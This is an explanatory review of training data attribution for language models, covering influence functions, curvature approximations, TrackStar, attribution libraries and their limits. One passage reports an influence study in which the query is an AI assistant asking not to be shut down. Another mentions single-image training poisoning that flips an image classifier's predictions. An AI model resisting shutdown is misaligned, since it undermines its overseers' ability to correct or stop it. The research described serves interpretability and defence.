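# Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models: What Influence Estimates Measure, and Whether They Survive Forgetting

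## What it means for training data to influence a model

Data attribution scores each example in a model's training data by how much it contributed to something the trained model does. By the 1970s, statisticians wanted to know how much a single bad measurement could change a fitted line, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the modern methods back to that work. In 2017, Koh and Liang applied one of the statisticians' tools, the influence function, to neural networks. Large language models have since made attribution both more sought after and more difficult. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes people who want to use it to choose better training data, trace a stated fact to its source, find text that an attacker planted, and pay the people whose writing went into a model. These uses do not all require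 the same quantity, and much of the confusion in the field comes from calling all of these quantities "influence".

### How a language model comes out of its data

A language model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has one trillion.

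Training starts from random weights. At each position in a real text, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows and records a loss of −log *p*. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one twentieth has a loss of 3.00 nats. The average loss per token over a passage measures how badly the model predicts that passage. The log-likelihood per token is the negative of this average, so it is higher when the model predicts the passage better.

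The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction and rate at which a small change of the weights changes it, and moves the weights a short way in the direction that brings the loss down. It does this for a batch of passages at a time. In symbols, step *t* turns the weights θ(*t*−1) into

θ(*t*) = θ(*t*−1) − η(*t*) × (average gradient over the batch),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (Most developers use a refinement such as the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately.) Developers usually lower the learning rate as the run goes on. Because of this decay, a passage in a late batch moves the weights less than the same gradient would have moved them earlier.

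Pretraining, the longest stage, uses text mostly from the web. FineWeb, a public collection, holds up to 15 trillion tokens, or 44 terabytes. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of instructions with good answers, and usually adjust it to human preferences with reinforcement learning. Each later stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers study the run afterwards. A number called the seed determines the output of the random number generator that sets the starting weights and the order of the batches. Two runs on the same data with different seeds end with different weights.

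Training does not record which texts changed which weights. Each step adds an update to the same weights, and all later steps start from the sum. Attribution methods therefore have to reconstruct the influence of a text afterwards.

### Taking one example away

Attribution starts with a query, which is a model output or test text that someone wants to trace back to the training data. The simplest method is to remove one training example, retrain the model, and measure how its behavior on the query changes. This change is the leave-one-out effect of that example on the query.

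The leave-one-out effect can be calculated exactly for a model with a single weight, such as one that fits a single number to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The best fit is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 on the fitted number is −2. Removing the 1 instead raises the mean to 5, so its effect is +1.

Whether the 10 helps or hurts depends on the query. Including it raises the squared error from 0 to 4 for a test value of 2, but lowers it from 49 to 25 for a test value of 9. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the established terms, calling the 10 an opponent of the first query and a proponent of the second. An influence score therefore always belongs to a pair of example and query, and a list of "the most influential documents" means little without a specified query.

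The effect also has no size limit. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 raises the fitted number to 251.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the same weakness with a straight line fitted to points on *y* = 2*x*, where adding one stray point at *x* = 5, *y* = 1.2 makes the fitted line nearly perpendicular to the correct one.

The effects of removing examples one at a time also don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing the 3 alone moves the fitted number from 4 to 4.33, and removing the 10 alone moves it to 2, so the two changes sum to −1.67. Removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the actual change is −2.5. This matters a great deal for language models because many web pages repeat the same facts. If five hundred pages state a fact, dropping any one of them may change nothing, while dropping all of them removes the fact from the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that groups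 of related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

Nobody can retrain a language model once for each example left out of its training data. If the average document in a collection the size of FineWeb is a thousand tokens long, the collection holds 15 billion documents, and measuring the leave-one-out effect of each would take 15 billion further pretraining runs. One run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

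Besides requiring a lot of compute, retraining a neural network without a given page does not produce a unique model. Many settings of the network's weights have about equally low loss, and the random seed helps determine which one a run reaches. The one-number model, by contrast, has a single best value that any sound fitting procedure finds. Deng and colleagues add that dropping one example from a large dataset often yields a model indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several retrained copies, because the variation between seeds is larger than the effect of dropping the example.

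A researcher can control for the noise by holding the seed fixed and comparing the original model with one trained identically except for the examples under study. This isolates the effect of those examples, but only for that seed and data order. Averaging over many seeds estimates the effect under the training recipe in general, which may differ considerably from the effect on the one model a company has released. Deng and colleagues cover methods for estimating each of these effects, and two such methods can disagree without either being wrong.

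### Four questions behind one word

Some people use influence to mean what would change if an example were removed and the model retrained. Others mean what the example contributed during the actual training run. The one-number model shows how far apart these two answers can be. Suppose the number starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards the example's own value. (This is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error with a learning rate of one quarter.) If the examples arrive in the order 10, 1, 2, 3, the number goes to 5, then 3, 2.5 and 2.75. The 10 moved the number by 5, but a run that skips only that step ends at 2.125, so removing the 10 changes the final value by 0.625. If the 10 had come last, its step would have moved the number by 3.94, and removing it would have changed the final value by the same amount.

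The dataset and the example are the same in both orders. Deng and colleagues distinguish families of methods on this point. Tracing methods add up the changes in the query's loss at the steps that used an example, while influence functions estimate how the final model would differ without that example.

Many people who ask where an answer came from want a text that supports it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two research communities had been using "attribution" to mean different things, and defines both. A source is corroborative if it contains the output's words, a paraphrase of them, or a statement from which the output follows. This test doesn't depend on the model, so the result would be the same for any model that gave the same answer, and the source need not come from the training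 data. A source is contributive if it belongs to the training data and a model trained without it would behave differently on the output.

A retrained model can answer differently in meaning or only in wording. In the running example from Worledge and colleagues, a model is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers "3,475 kilometers". If a model retrained without some source answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed, so the source contributed to it. If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same and the source did not contribute to its meaning, although the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot. The attribution methods that Worledge and colleagues surveyed measured the loss, so they are sensitive to phrasing, which a reader interested in facts might not expect.

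Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data at all. A publisher with a copyright complaint may need to establish only that. Showing that a text was in the data doesn't show that it influenced the model, since most single pages among billions will have left no measurable trace. Research on memorization connects membership and influence. Deng and colleagues quote a definition by Feldman and Zhang, who measure memorization as the probability that a model classifies an example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. This is the leave-one-out effect of an example on itself, averaged over the randomness of training.

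The moon question can be used to compare the four answers. Suppose the training data held five hundred near-identical encyclopedia pages giving the moon's diameter, and the page of interest happened to come first. Suppose the data also held a table of river lengths, and a space agency published a fact sheet on the moon after training had finished. Plausible answers would then be as follows.

| Text | Would removal and retraining change the answer? | Did it contribute during the run? | Does it support the answer? | Was it in the training data? |
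|---|---|---|---|---|
| The early encyclopedia page | No, 499 others remain | Yes, with a large drop in loss at its step | Yes | Yes |
| The table of river lengths | No, though the loss may shift slightly | A little, through the pattern of a number followed by "kilometers" | No | Yes |
| The later fact sheet | No | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the encyclopedia page's author asked for a share of the model's earnings. A share based on the removal test would be zero, while one based on the record of the training run would be substantial. The two figures can both be correct, so further measurement cannot settle which is fair.

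### How the surveys divide the field

Survey writers classify attribution methods differently, mostly because they have different questions in mind. Hammoudeh and Lowd, whose 2022 survey predates much of the work on large language models, sorted seven leading methods by how they compute influence. Retraining-based methods fit the model repeatedly on different subsets of the data. They include leave-one-out, downsampling, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that assigns credit by averaging an example's effect over many possible subsets. Gradient-based methods avoid retraining by comparing the gradients of training and test examples. Static methods, such as influence functions and representer points, use only the final weights, while dynamic methods, such as TracIn and HyDRA, follow the training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd warned that some of the definitions of influence behind these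 methods were "orthogonal", so a ranking based on one is a poor guide to a ranking based on another.

Deng and colleagues moved that warning to the center of their scheme. They ask of every method which model behavior it explains, to which training entities it gives scores, and by what measure. The behavior may be the loss on one test text or on a whole test set, or the way in which a loss evolves during training. The entities may be anything from single tokens to documents, groups of documents and whole domains such as news or computer code. For the measure they distinguish four main categories:

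- influence functions, which approximate removal from the final weights;
- weighted marginal contributions, the Shapley value and its relatives;
- training dynamics, which includes the trajectory methods that follow a run step by step;
- simulators, which learn to predict how a model would behave after training on a given subset of the data.

Deng and colleagues put TracIn and influence functions in separate categories, whereas the older scheme grouped them together because both use gradients. The change makes it easier to tell what a score means, but the new categories still don't sort methods entirely by purpose. TRAK, a widely used method, was introduced as a fast way to estimate a simulator, yet Deng and colleagues group it with influence functions because of its mathematics. Their training dynamics category includes both TracIn, which keeps a running total, and methods that follow the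 training run to estimate the effect of removing data.

Two other surveys are much broader. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) cover four possible origins of an output: the particular model that wrote it, a component inside that model, the training data, and external documents or user input at the time of the answer. For all four, they separate prior-based methods, which plant a recognizable marker before the output exists, from posterior-based methods, which infer the origin afterwards. For training data, the prior-based methods include watermarks hidden in the corpus and small proxy models that predict influence. The posterior-based methods include gradient methods, repeated retraining (which they consider generally infeasible for large language models), and retrieval of similar text.

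Hohensinner and colleagues reviewed 95 publications on provenance, transparency and traceability, with bias, privacy and tools as supporting topics. They divide attribution into provenance-preserving and provenance-inferring kinds. Their main example of provenance-preserving attribution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves documents and gives them to the model with the question, so it is known which documents the model received. Provenance-inferring attribution looks for sources that support an answer after it has been generated, for example through a web search.

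These papers disagree most sharply about whether similarity indicates influence. Pang and colleagues define the sourcing of training data by sensitivity, as finding which part of the data, if altered, would most change the probability of the output. They also include methods that rank training texts by their similarity to a query, openly assuming that the most similar texts had the greatest influence. Deng and colleagues put similarity methods in a residual category. Hohensinner and colleagues are more critical of the methods they class as inferring, and hold that sources found afterwards only simulate a trace. Their criticism is sound for a web search, which can return a page that the model never trained on. It is less obviously right for a search confined to the training data, where a similar text at least could have had an effect. Whether it did is an empirical question, as is whether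 training data density, the amount of training text close to a query in meaning, had an effect.

New methods still do not fit neatly into these categories. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a finished model on its own output, once to make that output more likely and once to make it less likely. They then look for the training texts whose loss changes most, rather than removing texts and measuring how the output changes. They regard finding the most influential data as a fundamental open problem. This is fair, since researchers have not yet agreed on which quantity to estimate.

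Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, doubt that researchers could agree on criteria for attribution by themselves. They define attribution broadly, as acknowledgment that a model used a work in some way to produce an output, whether the work was in the training data or supplied with the question. In their view, what needs acknowledging should depend on the purpose. A newsworthy claim needs a source but "grass is green" does not, and a novelist's style raises problems that matching strings of text cannot solve. They therefore propose that writers, readers, publishers, platforms and AI companies negotiate the criteria separately for each domain. These groups can decide which of the four questions to ask, but the answer to the removal question depends on what happens in a training run.

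Developers may also want attribution to guide pretraining decisions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution by its usefulness for those decisions, and cautions that a high influence score for past training does not guarantee that an example is worth training on again. An example can change the model a great deal early in training and have no further effect when it is repeated.

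## Influence functions and how they are computed at scale

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. It calculates how the trained model would change if a training example were given very slightly more or less weight, rather than deleted. Statisticians used it on datasets as small as 24 points. Current versions for models with billions of weights still start from the formula in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017).

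### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the *n* training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimize it. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss L on one example *z*, so that training minimizes

R(θ) + ε L(*z*, θ).

The minimum moves from θ* to a nearby point θ(ε). The gradient at any minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(*z*, θ(ε)) = 0.

This equation holds for every small ε, so its left side does not change as ε changes, and the derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that derivative has two parts. As the minimum moves, ∇R changes at a rate equal to the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives of R) times the rate of movement. The other part is the example's own gradient. Setting the sum to zero and solving for the rate of movement gives

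dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*).

The example pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, even a small change would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so the same push moves the weights less. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points.

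The last step is to go from the weights to the query *q*. By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at a rate equal to the query's gradient times the rate of movement:

dL(*q*)/dε = −∇L(*q*, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ*).

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*n*. The estimated change in the query's loss is therefore 1/*n* times the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example gradient, all computed from the finished model.

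Papers use opposite signs for influence, which regularly causes confusion. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative above, with its minus sign, so an example has negative influence if giving it more weight lowers the loss on the query. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) flips the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. Most later work on language models also gives helpful examples positive scores. Mixing up the two conventions makes the most harmful examples look like the most helpful.

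### The formula on four numbers

We can check the estimate on the one-number model, which has data 1, 2, 3 and 10, squared-error loss, and a best fit of 4. Each squared error has a second derivative of 2, so H is 2. The gradient of the 10's loss at the fitted value is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, so the fitted number moves at a rate of −½ × (−12) = 6 per unit of extra weight on the 10. Removing the 10 means ε = −¼, so the formula predicts a change of −1.5, compared with a true change of −2.

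The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature for all four examples, although only three remain once the 10 is removed. A fuller intermediate expression in Koh and Liang's derivation corrects this by replacing H with H + ε∇²L(*z*), the curvature after the change in weight. Here that is 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1.5 instead of 2, so the predicted change is −3/1.5 = −2, which is exactly right because the squared error is quadratic. The standard formula drops the correction because it vanishes as ε shrinks. For a mean of *n* numbers, the standard formula gives (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true change, so the shortfall is 25% with four numbers and negligible with a million.

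The formula's error can be larger when a group is removed. For removing the 3 and the 10 together, it adds +0.25 and −1.5 to get −1.25, half of the true −2.5. This can happen even in a large dataset, because a tiny share of the data can supply most of the curvature in some direction. Five hundred pages might do so if no others mention a certain fact. For such cases, Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the next term of the expansion in ε and found that it brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effects of removing groups. When only the 10 is removed, a second-order term changes the prediction from −1.5 to −1.875.

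Using the estimated change in the fitted number to estimate the change in the query's loss adds a second error. For a test value of 9, the query gradient is −10, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 raises the squared error by 15, but it rises by 24. For a test value of 2, the formula predicts a fall of 6, but the squared error starts at 4 and cannot go below zero. Both predictions have the right sign, and the formula ranks the four examples correctly for both test values. Most tests of influence functions compare rankings rather than sizes.

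### Why nobody inverts the Hessian of a large model

A model with *p* weights has a Hessian with *p*² entries. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries and would fill about 60 petabytes at four bytes each. GPT-3's Hessian has about 3 × 10²² entries. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of *p*³ operations. A neural network's Hessian also tends to have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards, which makes the inverse undefined or misleading. Researchers usually fix this by adding a small constant λ, known as damping, to the diagonal, but this also changes what the estimate means.

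Koh and Liang avoided forming the Hessian *H*. The formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient *v*, and multiplying *H* by a vector takes about as much compute as one gradient. One of their two solvers, later known as LiSSA, starts with *x* = *v* and repeats the update *x* ← *v* + (I − *H*)*x*. With a single weight, *H* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, *x* takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. Each update can use the curvature of one randomly drawn example in place of the full *H*. Once the solver has finished for a query, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product.

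Koh and Liang got encouraging results on small models. On a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes after removal and retraining. On a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86. For the network, though, they retrained for 30,000 steps from the final weights after each removal instead of from scratch, which favors a method based only on the loss near those weights. After flipping the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset, they found the flipped ones faster by checking the most influential emails first than by checking those with the highest loss. With a classifier of dogs and fish, they tried to reverse the prediction for each of 591 test images by making an invisible change to a single training image, and succeeded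 for 57% of them.

The iterative solvers were too slow for large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that a solver may need thousands of steps, each taking about as much computation as a gradient, and has to start over for every query. Before their work, the largest models used with influence functions were image models with 300 million weights. Larger models required an approximation of the Hessian that took less computation.

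### Gradient similarity

The approximation that needs the least compute replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of the query gradient and the example gradient. It measures how much one small gradient step on the example would lower the query's loss.

Leaving curvature out of an influence estimate can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose a model has two weights, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a query whose gradient is (1, 1). An example with gradient (10, 0) has a dot product of 10 with the query, and an example with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Applying the inverse Hessian divides the first score by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, so the scores become 0.1 and 1. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and found that, without the inverse Hessian, every training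 image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given 7, even though many of them were harmful.

Even this method has to compute a gradient for every training text by running the model forwards and backwards, and each gradient is as large as the model. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size without approximation. In a linear layer, the gradient from one token is the outer product of the layer's input *a* and the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A text's gradient is the sum of these products over its tokens, so the vectors contain all the information in it. One linear layer in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, has 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs. Its gradient has 68 million entries, while the vectors for a 512-token text have fewer than 12 million in total.

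The dot product of two gradients equals the sum, over all pairs of tokens from the two texts, of the dot product of the tokens' *a* vectors times the dot product of their *g* vectors. Two texts therefore score highly when the layer received similar inputs in both and similar changes to its outputs would reduce the loss.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) keeps much more of the Hessian. James Martens and Roger Grosse devised it in 2015 to speed up training. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues break it down into three simplifications in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025).

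The first approximation replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the Hessian that comes from the loss curving as the model's outputs change and drops the part that comes from the outputs curving as the weights change. The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature, so adding a little damping always makes it invertible. The dropped part shrinks as the model's predictions on its training examples get closer to perfect.

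The second simplification ignores interactions between layers. This splits the matrix into blocks, one per layer, that a computer can invert separately.

A single block is still far too big to invert. For the Qwen layer above, it would have 68 million squared, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁵, entries. K-FAC's third simplification treats the inputs *a* and the output gradients *g* as statistically independent, so the block factors into two much smaller matrices, A and S. A holds the average products of pairs of entries in *a*, and S holds the same averages for *g*. For the Qwen layer, A and S together have 372 million entries. They are small enough to invert, but they still have more than five times as many entries as the layer has weights, and memory is the method's main computational burden.

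The independence assumption can be badly wrong. In a layer with one input and one output, if *a* and *g* are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the other half, the curvature is the average of (*a* × *g*)², which is 8. K-FAC estimates it as the average of *a*² times the average of *g*², which is 2 × 2 = 4. The influence score is divided by the curvature, so halving the curvature doubles the score.

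EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this part of the error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds in weight space but measures the average squared gradient along each of them, which requires another pass over the data used for fitting. In the example, it gets the correct value of 8. In a real layer, the directions may also be wrong, and EK-FAC cannot correct them.

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to scale influence functions to a language model with 52 billion weights. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of the older iterative solver, and the inverse-Hessian step was orders of magnitude faster. They still had to compute gradients for the training texts. To reduce the computation per query, they scored dozens of queries in the same pass, and in some searches they first used TF-IDF, a standard measure of keyword overlap, to select candidate texts.

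Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) compared models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights, and found that the kind of text ranked most influential changed with model size. In one query, an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 texts shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest, the top text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, followed by a story about a man close to death in a desert. English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query in the larger models. Influence followed roughly a power law, with a small fraction of the texts accounting for most of it, but no handful of texts was enough to explain a typical answer. An odd weakness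 was that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query.

These findings describe what the formula ranks highly. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain a 52-billion-weight model to see whether its answers changed, and they checked their estimates against a more local target than full retraining. They also left out the attention layers, searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and analyzed pretrained models even where the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant. Even so, the shift from shared strings to shared themes is hard to attribute to the method alone, since they applied the same approximation to every model size.

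### TrackStar

EK-FAC has to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries because full gradients are too large to store. TrackStar compresses the gradients once and stores the compressed versions for reuse. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed it at Google DeepMind for a model with 8 billion weights, as described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They ran more than five thousand queries over the model's whole pretraining set of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, while earlier studies of models this large had searched samples of the data for fewer than a hundred queries.

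TrackStar processes every training text and every query in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, the square root of a running average of its squared value. The optimizer, Adafactor, already keeps these averages during training.
3. Compress the result by multiplying the gradient matrices on both sides by random matrices. This reduces 8 billion entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products.
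4. Multiply by R^(−½), where R is a matrix built from the compressed gradients' products with each other.
5. Scale the vector to length one.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. R replaces the Hessian, and because the vectors for the training text and the query each include a factor of R^(−½), their product contains R⁻¹. The optimizer correction in step 2 also serves as a crude Hessian, one that treats each weight separately. It comes before the compression because the random matrices mix the weights together, which makes it impossible to correct individual outliers afterward.

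R is a weighted average of two matrices, one from the training texts and one from the queries. Chang and colleagues added the second because their queries all followed templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and texts that merely resembled a template kept ranking highest. Including the queries' own gradients in R reduces the weight of the roughly one thousand directions that the queries have most in common. The resulting score reflects what is particular to one query, which helps trace a fact but leaves out influence on the task in general.

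Scaling each gradient to length one also discards how strongly a text pushed on the weights, because the score becomes a cosine, which depends only on direction. A TrackStar score of 0.2 therefore does not estimate a change in the loss, and adding up such scores does not predict the effect of removing a group of texts.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless found that scaling to length one helped the most. For each query, they took the ten highest-ranked of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, gave the finished model one further training step on each, and recorded the average rise in the probability of the right answer. The rise was 0.35% with plain dot products, 0.65% with scaling, 0.85% with scaling and R, and 0.90% with the full method. When they searched the pretraining data itself, with the optimizer correction always on, the rise went from 0.04% to 1.95% with scaling and to 2.11% with the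 mixed R. Long documents tend to have large gradients, so without scaling they outrank relevant ones.

This test favors texts that can still teach the finished model something, which may not be the texts it learned from. The top-ranked passages often did not state the fact in question.

The compressed gradients for the 8-billion-weight model took up 87 terabytes. At full size, they would have taken up more than ten million terabytes. The compression lost some information, since accuracy was still rising with the size of the compressed vectors when Chang and colleagues ran out of memory for larger ones.

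### Current tools and scale

Until recently, research groups mostly had to write this software themselves. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI that covers gradient similarity, K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, as well as MAGIC and SOURCE, two methods that follow the training run. On one machine with eight A100 processors, the library handled models of up to 72 billion weights with gradient similarity but only 14 billion with EK-FAC, because the curvature matrices take up so much memory.

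A user can store the gradients for later queries or score texts as they stream past. Streaming saves disk space but requires another pass over the texts for each new set of queries. Bergson also handles behavior that has no reference text. The user has the model write several answers and another model rate how strongly each one shows the behavior. Weighting the answers' gradients by these ratings gives the query gradient.

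Quirke and colleagues recommend following the training run as closely as the budget allows. The developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so users can follow this advice only for their own fine-tuning. To attribute such a model's behavior to its pretraining data, they have to use an influence function or gradient similarity, and they need access to that data.

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Google, published dattri-LLM in September 2026. For each layer and operation, the library estimates whether it is more efficient to work with full gradients or with the pairs of vectors that produce them. On four H200 processors, it ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a Qwen model with 110 billion weights, and on average it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Part of its lead on K-FAC and EK-FAC comes from compressing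 each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers apiece before building the curvature matrices, which the Bergson and Kronfluence libraries built at full size.

The amount of training data is therefore now a bigger obstacle than model size. With gradient similarity, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 texts of 512 tokens per second on the 110-billion-weight model. At that rate, one pass over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take the four processors about 135 years. Four thousand processors working in perfect parallel would need seven weeks.

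To test how much accuracy is lost through compression, Liu and colleagues trained three existing models a little further on 512 short texts. They then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one text each time, and compared the resulting changes in loss with the scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and the time needed to score 64 queries on the largest model.

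| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) | Seconds, OLMo-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 3,444 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 126 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 368 |

Compression made little difference on the two smaller models. On OLMo-3 it cut the time by a factor of 27 but also reduced the correlation by a quarter, making compressed EK-FAC's correlation lower than TrackStar's. All three methods did worse on the larger models than on GPT-2. The further training lasted only 16 steps, so these correlations are weak evidence about attribution over a full pretraining run.

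In a different test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times with different parts of the data left out, and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining texts predicted how the loss on each query varied across the retrained models. This measure, called the linear datamodeling score, is also a rank correlation. EK-FAC scored 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, while MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the training run, scored 0.983.

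### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

It is unclear whether a more accurate Hessian would narrow this large gap, because the derivation assumes a model at the exact minimum of its loss. When the model isn't at that minimum, the true Hessian won't necessarily give the best estimate.

Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for the exact calculation. The networks classified 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits from a dataset of 1,797. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the data and compared the results with the scores from each approximation. The exact Hessian did best or tied for best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave better attribution.

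However, the size of an approximation's error in the Hessian poorly predicted how much it reduced attribution quality. In networks trained for ten passes over the data, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for less than 4% of the total error between the exact Hessian and K-FAC, but for 72% of the loss in attribution quality. After a thousand passes, it accounted for 5% of that loss, and the largest share, 47%, came from ignoring interactions between layers. Those interactions also grew stronger in deeper networks. This could matter for language models, which have many layers and are rarely trained to convergence, but Hong and colleagues warn that their ranking of the approximations may not carry over to larger models or other architectures.

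Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and found that the eigenvalue correction, the step from K-FAC to EK-FAC, did not clearly improve attribution, although it had consistently helped on the digits. Besides using different models, they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, scaled the results to length one, and judged a method by whether it retrieved texts with a known grammatical feature or fact. Chang and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding on language models, since R made a modest difference once they had scaled the gradients.

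A more accurate curvature approximation is probably worth using where memory allows, especially for predicting the effect of removing data. None of the tests on language models included the exact Hessian, so they cannot show how much of the gap between EK-FAC's 0.257 and MAGIC's 0.983 comes from the approximations and how much from the formula itself.

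## What an influence function estimates when its assumptions fail

The influence function formula assumes that the model is at the exact minimum of its loss, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the retrained model ends up close to the original. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and the formula predicts the results of retraining it well. Large language models generally meet none of them. Their influence scores still often look sensible, so several research groups have tried to work out what the formula measures, if not the leave-one-out effect.

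### How language models break the assumptions

Developers stop training a language model when the data or the budget runs out, so the gradient of the average loss isn't zero at the final weights. Further training would move the weights even if no example were removed.

Influence estimates also become unreliable in directions where the loss is flat or curves downward. Inverting a curvature of 0.001 multiplies an example's estimated effect on the weights by 1,000, and inverting a negative curvature reverses the effect. Damping can prevent both, but Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report a curvature of about −5 in an image classifier. A damping constant large enough to offset that would obscure the differences among the smaller curvatures.

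The loss also has many minima, and *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes how a small change in the data can make training "basin hop" to a different minimum. The slope and curvature around the original weights do not show when this will happen.

Reinforcement learning also breaks the assumption that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The model trains on answers it wrote itself, so removing an early example changes what it writes later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates the effect of removal when the learner retrains on the recorded data from the effect when the changed learner collects new data. In one of its examples, where a simple learner chooses between options for a reward, the two effects have opposite signs. Influence functions treat the data as fixed, so they can at best estimate the first effect.

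### The response of the finished model

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that influence estimates for neural networks accurately approximate a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the result of retraining. They were responding to Basu, Pope and Feizi, who had found that the estimates often disagree with retraining and concluded that they were "fragile".

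To compute this response for an example *z*, start from the final weights θˢ, wherever training stopped, and find the weights θ that minimize

(1/*n*) Σ *Dᵢ*(θ, θˢ) − ε L(*z*, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

The Bregman divergence *Dᵢ* measures how far the predictions on training example *i* have moved from those of the finished model. With the loss that language models use, minimizing it is equivalent to training on the finished model's predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The middle term favors a higher loss on *z*, and the last keeps the weights close to where they were. The resulting model is worse at predicting *z* but otherwise changes as little as possible.

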